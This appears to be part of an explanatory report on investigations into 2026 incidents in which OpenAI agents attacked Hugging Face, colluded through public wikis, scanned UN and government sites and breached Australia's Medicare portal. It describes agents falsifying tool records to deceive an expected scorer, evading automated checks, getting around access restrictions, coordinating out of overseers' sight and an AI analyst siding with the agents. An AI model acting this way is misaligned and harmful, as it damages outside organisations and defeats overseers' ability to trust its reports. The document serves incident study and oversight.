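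An error of a few minutes in the estimated times can change which agent appears to have done something first, though it matters little to the overall account of a four-day attack. Three agents seem to have falsified a tool record before the agent whose method spread. Wijk and colleagues suggest that those three may not have publicised their methods, or that the estimated times may be wrong.

### How much of the activity the transcripts captured

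On their second visit, in early August, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only 3 of the 15 to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced 6, so the investigators' search had missed some matches. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. It concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

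The investigators had already asked for broader data, but OpenAI had preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take too long. After the check, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July, on either model, that mentioned the board's address. This search was much less likely to miss agents that had organised the work without attacking anything themselves.

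Wijk and colleagues drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced them through the full set:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the tool call that posted the message | 93 |
| Identified the likely agent, but not the action that posted the message | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

(A finer breakdown in their report adds up to 101, so one of its categories is presumably out by one.)

For 99 of the messages, they had a transcript from the agent responsible. They therefore believe that few authors are missing and that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. But they found the action itself for only 93 messages, so they believe that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of the activity.

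The difference is due to gaps in the transcripts. Some transcripts ended hours before the agent's last message. Others were missing a stretch because the agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, had reset to an earlier state. A reset also erased the agent's memory of that stretch, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent's chain of thought mentions finding messages it had written but did not remember sending.

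With a sample of only 100, the 95% confidence intervals are about 95% to 100% for authors and 86% to 97% for actions, so "well over 95%" is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone justifies. A separate calculation, based on when the resets occurred, suggested that they had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the tracing results.

Both estimates apply only to messages on the main board. OpenAI thinks this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package service, a figure that Wijk and colleagues find plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also passed some files through outside services. The estimates are less informative about what the agents did between messages, because a reset could erase an hour of commands from an agent that posted nothing during that hour.

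### What the wider dataset corrected

Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators first thought meant a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, they could trace the messages to their authors and discovered that it was a name. One agent had named itself after its task and started the main board with a request for help. About ten hours later, PHASEONE[big] arrived, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget. It took a similar name, received the first agent's notes and began to assign work to others, becoming one of the main organisers.

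Wijk and colleagues had not been sure that names on the board referred to the same agents from one message to the next. The wider dataset let them trace almost any message, and they found that names usually did. They could then follow an agent's part in a project over several days. On the same visit, they also found falsified tool records in the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

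### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Three circumstances seen in the transcripts explain the attack fairly well: impossible tasks, a mistaken belief about scoring, and the influence of other agents.

Some ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved as intended because the specified weakness doesn't allow the required attack. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, and estimate that it affects 30–40% of tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

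This association is very strong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having an impossible task. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and agents with impossible tasks have more reason to keep working. An investigator could separate the two effects by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same budget and stopping them all after the same amount of work.

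The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the answers would have passed. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked.

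Messages from other agents then led many more to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the solutions and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. The transcripts seem to support Wijk and colleagues' account, but not decisively. The labels rely on the agents' own stated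 reasons, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them carefully. An agent looking for records of earlier attempts could also have wanted them either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions.

### What the records could not explain

The outside team could not use counterfactual replay to measure the effect of requests to join the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. The team could show that agents joined soon after reading such requests, but not how many would have joined without them.

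The transcripts also don't show why the attack slowed. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the most important coordinators. Hugging Face didn't shut out the remaining agents until the following day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs but don't know what, and OpenAI's list of key events doesn't mention it.

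The outside team was not allowed to investigate training. OpenAI did that itself, using AI to review the reasoning from millions of earlier runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program from its outputs got access to the original, copied it and received full credit.

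OpenAI believes that the improvised message boards developed out of training in which agents collaborated through an official tool. This is plausible, since agents that learn to benefit from messages might well look for other ways to send them. But a rise during one training run doesn't show what caused it. As with the flattering GPT-4o in 2025, testing this properly would require retraining the model without the suspected tasks, which OpenAI doesn't report doing.

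OpenAI reports that when it repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public products, the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that configuration makes a large difference, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it used.

### Falsified records inside the transcripts

Some agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make the record of a tool call differ from what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST".

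The true share is probably higher, because the search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. The investigators also could not rule out a perfect falsification, which would leave no evidence in the transcript. They argue that agents able to remove all evidence would probably also have left some partly successful attempts, and they found none. They found many attempts to edit earlier parts of a transcript, but no successful ones. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on searches that had already missed simpler cases.

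The board could have been altered too. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it. The investigators think changes were unlikely, because the agents had little reason to make them and because every attempt the investigators saw to delete a message had failed. But they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. The statement may not cover the ExploitGym runs, since it appears in a discussion of training, or the monitors may use a different log. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Dai and colleagues' experiments with altered records suggest that the best check would be a second record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's own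 logs could partly provide one for the commands that agents ran on its servers.

The investigators concluded that agents often tried to avoid automated checks but rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code changes on Hugging Face. The investigators also found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person to what was going on, but none did.

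### AI analysts that took the agents' side

The three investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many had several million tokens, and even at one million each, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent directing many others. Safety filters at first blocked their requests, as they had blocked Hugging Face's, but OpenAI could give them a version without the filters.

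The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand but expect that other errors remain.

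Bias may be a bigger problem than mistakes of this kind, because it pushes many findings in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look like a routine test. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

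GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they think they might not have noticed. Undetected lying would particularly affect the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding depends on what the analysts chose to report. It would affect the message tracing less, since a person can check whether a tool call contains a given message. Repeating some of the searches with another company's model would have shown how much the results depended on the analyst. The investigators could also have measured the analyst's error rate by testing it on transcript passages that people had already labelled.

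### What OpenAI could leave out

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. It limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty, so the report paraphrases many others, and it removed details of how the research model had been trained and used. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because the investigators knew what had been removed, but it can't cover evidence they never saw.

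Wijk and colleagues say they accepted these terms because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Even under these terms, OpenAI supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The original agreement was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate.

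The investigation also drew criticism for its small team and narrow scope. It mostly excluded the agents' earlier message boards, which dated back to May, and the events of 19 July, when agents gained extensive control of some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's report covers both and shows that the boundary was somewhat artificial. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that agents had left in the package service during the earlier activity. An investigator with only the 19 July records would not know where that material came from.

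The outside team also could not examine how OpenAI had responded to earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's report, staff investigated an alert on 27 June and linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the service and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance.

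OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It doesn't say how many false alarms this monitoring would have raised, which affects how seriously staff would have taken the alert. In June, staff received a genuine warning, correctly identified its source and let the test continue.

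## September and October 2026: Tracing agents from outside through public records

OpenAI let the outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack read the agents' reasoning. In early September 2026, another group described a separate episode without the company's help, using records that anyone could download. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, had been searching the internet with the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd and their colleagues for signs of unauthorised agent activity. The group found it on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit.

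DseWiki was 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. According to the group's report, collusion.wiki, AI agents began posting there on 24 May and mostly stopped on 22 June. They seem to have been answering timed research questions, usually in sets of five. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. Many agents received the same questions, so one agent's answer could save another the search. OpenAI apparently meant them to read the web without writing to it, but they found a way to post answers and advice for each other.

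### Rebuilding the wiki from its edit history

Von Arx and colleagues collected about 18,000 posts, most of them from DseWiki, which agents had written under more than 3,700 self-chosen names. The site's moderator had deleted many of the pages in June, but their text usually remained in the edit history, so the researchers could rebuild them.

Some pages are permanently lost because of how the sites store edits. DseWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, and Fractal, another wiki the agents used, saves every edit longer than 100. If a moderator deleted a page that contained only shorter edits, no copy may have survived. Only a few pages were lost this way, but a page that answered a question with just a number would be especially likely to be one of them. A count of shared answers based on the surviving pages would therefore probably be slightly too low.

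The number of names is not a reliable count of the agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same one. Many names included a date, as in "OAIResearchMar26", apparently because each agent had been told it was running on a different, randomly chosen date. Sorting the messages by these dates would put them in the wrong order, so the timeline has to come from the server's timestamps.

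It was fairly easy to tell agents from people on a site that hardly anyone used. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June, and the messages were about the kind of narrow factual questions developers use to train and test models. On a busy wiki, the same clues would have led to more mistakes.

### OpenAI's agents, an impersonator or a customer

Von Arx and colleagues concluded that the agents ran on OpenAI's models and that OpenAI itself was running them. They needed separate evidence for each part, because someone could have pretended to be OpenAI's agents, and an outside customer could have run agents on OpenAI's models. Most of their clues are weaker against one of these alternatives than the other:

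| Clue | Could an impersonator have produced it? | Could a customer have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| About half of the names suggested OpenAI | Yes, anyone can type a name | Yes, if the agents knew whose model they ran on |
| 98.5% of the agents' edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure addresses | Yes, by renting Azure servers | Yes, in the same way |
| ChatGPT's page-fetching tool usually opened a page within minutes of an edit | Only by getting ChatGPT to open the pages | Probably, if the agents could use the tool |
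| People visited from addresses registered to OpenAI | No, but staff might have come to look at a hoax | No, but staff might have been investigating a customer |

The names are weak evidence by themselves, but the setting strengthens them somewhat, since an impersonator would have had little reason to spend weeks posting tens of thousands of words on a site with no readers. The use of Azure is also weak evidence. OpenAI uses it heavily, and Von Arx and colleagues consider OpenAI the leading AI developer most reliant on it, but many other companies use it too.

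The page fetches are much better evidence against an impersonator. OpenAI publishes the addresses the tool uses, and the researchers counted 380,901 requests from them in June alone. Anyone can ask ChatGPT to open a web page, but doing so hundreds of thousands of times, shortly after the right edits, would take a great deal of work. The fetches do much less to rule out a customer.

Thirteen addresses from blocks registered to OpenAI visited the wiki from 21 June, with browsing patterns that looked human. Von Arx and colleagues attributed another 42 addresses to employees because they behaved similarly, but this attribution is less certain. The agents stopped posting the day after the first visit, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the activity and shut it down. That is probably right, but OpenAI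 could also have shut down a customer's agents by closing the customer's account.

The case that the agents did not belong to a customer therefore depends on other arguments. OpenAI's cloud coding product gave customers no automated way to start so many machines, so a customer would have had to set up its own servers on Azure. Running agents on this scale for six weeks would have been expensive, and the researchers could not find the questions in any public test. They also thought OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried to do to the wiki. None of this rules out a well-funded company training its own research agents. The argument about safeguards is particularly uncertain, since safeguards sometimes fail and OpenAI disputed an outside expert's view that the agents had tried to hack the site.

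OpenAI confirmed the attribution on 5 September, in a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company wrote that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", which suggests that the agents were not a customer's. It said it had not disclosed the incident earlier because it considered it similar to examples of misaligned behaviour that it had already published. The statement doesn't list the sites, give the number of agents or explain whether they were in training or being tested. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

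### Matching strings, names and questions

Once the wiki's contents were public, other people could search for the same material elsewhere. Volunteers began finding more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe six sets of findings that Reuters reviewed, three from social media and three that investigators shared privately.

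Many investigators took a string of data from the wiki and looked for an identical string posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others looked for the same or similar usernames, or for pages about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer was in Iowa. In some cases, investigators could trace the activity to Azure addresses. The searches led to old wikis, sites for storing text, and link shorteners run by two universities. One of the wikis was a chemistry site that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008.

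The investigators disagreed on the number of sites. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found messages on at least 10, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gives another minimum. Some of the difference may come from how investigators defined a site, since one man in Austria hosts six of the affected wikis, which could count as one site or six. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number above 10.

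The agreement among the six groups is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all started from the same wiki. If someone had planted a misleading string there, all six could have followed it to the same wrong site. Their agreement is better evidence that the matches exist than that OpenAI's agents made them.

### How far each clue should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such clues. Let $A$ mean that a particular company's agents wrote a page, and let $E$ be a clue:

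$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The left side is the odds after seeing the clue, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the clue is if the company's agents wrote the page than if someone else did.

Suppose an investigator finds a strange page, dated June, on an old chess forum. All the numbers here are invented. The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that the agents from a known wiki wrote it. The page came from a large cloud provider that the company uses, and it contains a 30-character string that also appears on the wiki.

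| Clue | Probability if the company's agents wrote the page | Probability if someone else did | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 90% | 45% | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Matching string | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 150 to 1 |

The cloud provider raises the probability only from 20% to 33%, because many other people use it. The string raises it to over 99%, even though most of the agents' pages would not contain such a match. A clue can be strong evidence even if it is uncommon among the agents' pages, as long as it is far rarer everywhere else.

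The investigator then notices that the page's author has the same username as an agent on the wiki. Suppose that, taken alone, this would happen 40% of the time if the agents wrote the page and 0.5% of the time if someone else did. The ratio is 80, and multiplying again gives odds of 12,000 to 1. But this counts much of the same evidence twice. If someone else wrote the page, the likeliest explanation for the matching string is that they copied it from the wiki, and they could easily have copied the username too. The investigator needs the probability of the second clue given the first:

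$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, A)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not } A)} = \frac{0.8}{0.5} = 1.6$$

The correct odds in this example are 150 × 1.6, or 240 to 1. The company's agents almost certainly wrote the page, but the username added very little evidence.

The date also matters because hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about DseWiki before 4 September, so few people could have copied from it. After that, a hoaxer could find plenty of suitable strings. If the invented page dated from late September and copying raised the 0.1% to 3%, the string's ratio would fall from 300 to 10, and the odds after the first two clues would be only 5 to 1. Investigators therefore need a timestamp from the site or an independent archive rather than a date written in the message.

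### Records kept by a scanner and an archive

Transluce, an independent research lab, found traces of agents in the records of urlquery.net, a security service. Anyone can submit a web address to the service, which opens the page and by default publishes a report on it. Agents had been using it to reach pages they could not open directly, and the reports preserved many of their requests. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published data on about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

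In May and June, agents that had failed to get data in ordinary ways attempted simple attacks on three data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the US statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues found no sign that these attacks worked. Based on shared targets, tactics and timing, they directly linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents, but they did not claim a direct link for the attempt on the university.

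The timing is probably the strongest of these links. Thousands of scans from mid-April onwards used a distinctive method and targeted many of the same data sources as the wiki agents, and this activity collapsed on the same day as the wiki posts. Separate operators interested in the same statistics would have had no reason to stop together. Cable and colleagues were less confident about scans from November 2025, which were simpler and linked to the later ones mainly by their targets. They also found similar activity as late as 16 September, so the June shutdown did not end all of it.

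The records seem to show agents becoming more aggressive, from plain lookups in November to attempted attacks in May. Cable and colleagues write that this is consistent with agents learning the behaviour in training but doesn't prove it. OpenAI could also have switched to a different model, set harder questions or tightened the restrictions. Only its training records could distinguish these explanations.

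A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. On 17 June, the day after activity on the wiki jumped, agents had used the archive to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. The requests contained codes for a school year, a statistic and individual states. The meanings of these codes on the site matched a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four southern states. The question is in DeepSearchQA, a public test from Google.

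This shows unusually clearly what the agents were probably trying to do, but it is weak evidence of who was running them, because any developer can use a public test. A tag beginning with "oai" is more specific evidence. It appears in over 10,000 of the requests, and 99.6% of those combined the codes needed for that question. However, anyone could have added such a tag, and about 95% of the requests didn't have it. The date and the use of Arquivo.pt fit other activity attributed to OpenAI, so it is reasonable to attribute these requests to OpenAI too, but this attribution is weaker than the one for the wiki.

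Cable and colleagues were more cautious about 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained simple attacks. The requests resembled the other activity and came from the same period, but the lab did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

### The UN statistics portal

Transluce's data included many requests to UNCTADstat, the statistics portal of the UN's trade and development body, but the lab had not examined them in detail. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, counted about 16,500 scans of the portal between 13 April and 19 June. The agents were trying to retrieve public figures on subjects such as food trade and countries' productive capacity.

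The attribution begins with two scans on the evening of 6 June, the later at 22:40. At 23:20, a user called PublicDataResearchAgentT93214 created a page on FractalWiki that listed the exact web addresses from those scans. Rowan H-J then checked the wikis' access logs, which showed that people or agents had used 54 Azure addresses to create that page and to make other edits and searches about the UN data. They had also used 45 of them to edit DseWiki.

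The identical web addresses connect the scans to the FractalWiki page. Someone else could have copied them from the scanner's public reports, but would have had to find them within 40 minutes and post them on an obscure wiki. The 45 shared Azure IP addresses connect the page to agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. Azure can give the same IP address to different customers at different times, so one match would be weak evidence. But 45 matches out of 54 are very hard to explain by chance.

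This is strong evidence for the two scans on 6 June, but it extends to all 16,500 only if the same operator was responsible throughout. Labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1" and "OAI_META_1312" on some of the agents' pages suggest that it was, though they are as easy to fake as usernames. Rowan H-J considers it highly likely that OpenAI's agents scanned the portal, but could not establish whether they were the same agents as on the wikis or had questions from the same set.

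OpenAI did not confirm this attribution. A spokeswoman said the company was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing, according to Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*. TechRadar, in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, interpreted the reply as implying "some form of ownership", but a company might offer the same briefing before knowing whose agents were involved.

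### Asymmetric Security's 48 hours

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, searched public data over a weekend for further activity by OpenAI's agents. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the company's initial findings, published on 28 September, named 55 organisations' websites and covered March to 20 September. The websites included the FBI's crime statistics site and those of the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

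The company published its fuller report, *Rogue Agents Investigation*, on 1 October. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found that agents had reached test versions of some websites. As far as the investigators knew, all the data returned was publicly available. They also found unsuccessful searches for files that might contain private information. They started from activity that others had already attributed to OpenAI, so their report is better evidence of how far that activity extended than of whether the attribution was right.

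Some of the agents' methods left records that were later erased or that outsiders could not open, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data. The company's co-founder Pippa Thompson thought that the agents might have been deliberately covering their tracks. But Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the company could not tell whether the agents meant to do so or were using whatever worked within the limits of a test. The public record would look the same whether an agent opened a private account to hide its requests or because the account allowed more of them. Headlines about agents hiding their traces therefore went beyond the evidence.

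Zainab Ali Majid, another co-founder, said OpenAI is the main party with access to its agents' reasoning, while the affected organisations have some records of their own, according to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*. The reasoning might show why an agent opened an account, and a website's server logs might show what the agent took.

### Prompts, private accounts and the total extent

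Public traces seldom include an agent's instructions. Rowan H-J had to infer the questions about UN data from the requests, and even the Department of Education case revealed only a probable test question, without the system prompt or scoring rules. Von Arx's group had thousands of messages and still could not tell whether the agents were in training or being tested. They also lacked the chain of thought, and without it, a message asking for an answer shows that an agent wanted help but not whether it knew that asking was against the rules.

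The public reports don't include activity in private accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) explains that agents tried to register an account with urlquery.net on 14 June. Account holders can keep their scans private, so if any agents succeeded in registering, the public reports may mostly show their earlier or less successful attempts.

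The Australian case suggests how much public records can miss. The public scans showed agents retrieving one already public file from the health institute. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI's models also accessed non-public files on Australian public health websites that June, although these may have been on sites other than the institute's, such as the Medicare portal that an agent breached. Transluce was right to say only that it saw no successful attacks in the records it could examine.

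OpenAI's public responses confirmed some of the attributions but left others open:

| Activity | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Messages on DseWiki and other sites | Confirmed that its agents wrote to "several internet sites", without naming them |
| The 10 to 23 further sites | Did not directly address the number |
| Intrusions into Australian government websites | Acknowledged its involvement |
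| Scans of the UN portal | Was reviewing the findings and offered the UN a briefing |
| Asymmetric Security's 55 websites | Was reviewing its models' activity, and described most of it as routine research |

A representative also said an initial review had found some overlap between activity described by outsiders and cases the company had already investigated, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*. The statement doesn't specify which activity overlapped, so it is a weaker admission than it might appear.

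Nobody outside OpenAI could estimate the total. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." OpenAI later reported that it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more (The Business Times, *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*). OpenAI's count can't simply be compared with Asymmetric Security's 55, because the two lists may include different organisations. To measure what the public searches had missed, an investigator would need to know which organisations OpenAI notified and why.

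## Late 2026: Who sees the records, how long they are kept and who must be told

OpenAI notified several organisations, including Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent got into the agency's statistics portal in June, and Services Australia learned of it only when OpenAI emailed in September.

### From the breach to the announcement

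OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which offered researchers aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. When the portal refused some of its requests, the model got around the restrictions.

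The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them. The table adds dates from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and an Associated Press report carried by WBOI, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

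| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal (still 18 June in the US) |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI's security team finds and documents the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency |
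| By 19 September | The prime minister's office knows |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Press reports disagree on some dates. The Associated Press mistakenly put the breach in July. TechRadar counted 84 days between the breach and the email, but it used an American date for the first and an Australian date for the second. The true gap was just under 83 days. The difference matters little to the complaint about delay, but an investigator who compared OpenAI's transcript with the portal's server logs without converting between time zones could search the wrong day.

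OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability within five days of receiving the email, including a weekend and the day and a half before anyone read the email. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

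### What the agent read and wrote

At first the public knew little about what the agent had done. Albanese said the agent had reached public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had not been compromised. OpenAI told the press that the information accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. TechRadar reported that the agent had also written files to an internal server.

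The released documents settle part of this. OpenAI had told Services Australia on 10 September that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. The public simply heard about it later. On 28 September, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology with a longer account, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) summarises. The two accounts differ:

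| | Email of 10 September | Statement of 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Files written | One small test file | "Files", with no number |
| Internal files | Read portions of program files and settings | Retrieved internal files |
| Credentials | No evidence of access | Retrieved |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | Not accessed |

The difference over credentials is the most serious, because a stolen password may still work elsewhere after the agency closes the portal. OpenAI may have learned more between the two dates, or it may have initially overlooked a password in a settings file. The agent's transcript should show which files it read. Server logs from June, if Services Australia still has them, could provide an independent check.

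In September, Marles described the agents' contact with three other Australian organisations as "entirely normal". OpenAI's later account also made the agents' activity on those organisations' sites look less harmless. According to IT-Online's summary, agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and a New South Wales crime statistics tool had returned internal settings and logs.

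Australian officials also did not have the agent's instructions. Albanese assumed the interest in medicine spending was commercial. OpenAI's records showed that the topic came from one of many research questions used to train and test models.

### Searching past runs

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching old training and evaluation runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had complained about the portal. The search covers billions of runs. It costs over US$500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

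By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it without authorisation to pay for something.

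Stored runs can reveal evidence that a victim's own records can't. In both cases, the chain of thought shows the model questioning whether its actions were ethical or permitted and then going ahead. The records of the hospital case also show which of the agent's answers an automated grader accepted and which it rejected. These marks help an investigator examine whether training rewarded the behaviour, although alone they don't show how much they changed the model.

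A search like this has to cover nearly everything, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 2 billion runs contain a break-in, or one in 10 million. The probability that a random sample of a million runs contains none of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10^7}\right)^{10^6} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

So the company would have a 90% chance of finding nothing. If software instead read every run and recognised 60% of break-ins, the company would find about 120 and miss about 80. It would also miss any incident whose transcript it had deleted or never stored.

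An interim result needs a date because later findings can change it, as the Australian cases show. OpenAI's review had identified four affected Australian organisations by mid-August. On 29 September, it found that agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. This was the sixth Australian government site it reported. The Guardian attributed the delay to the volume of data.

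Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with the country's government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This finding is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic kept the relevant transcripts and its search could recognise such interactions.

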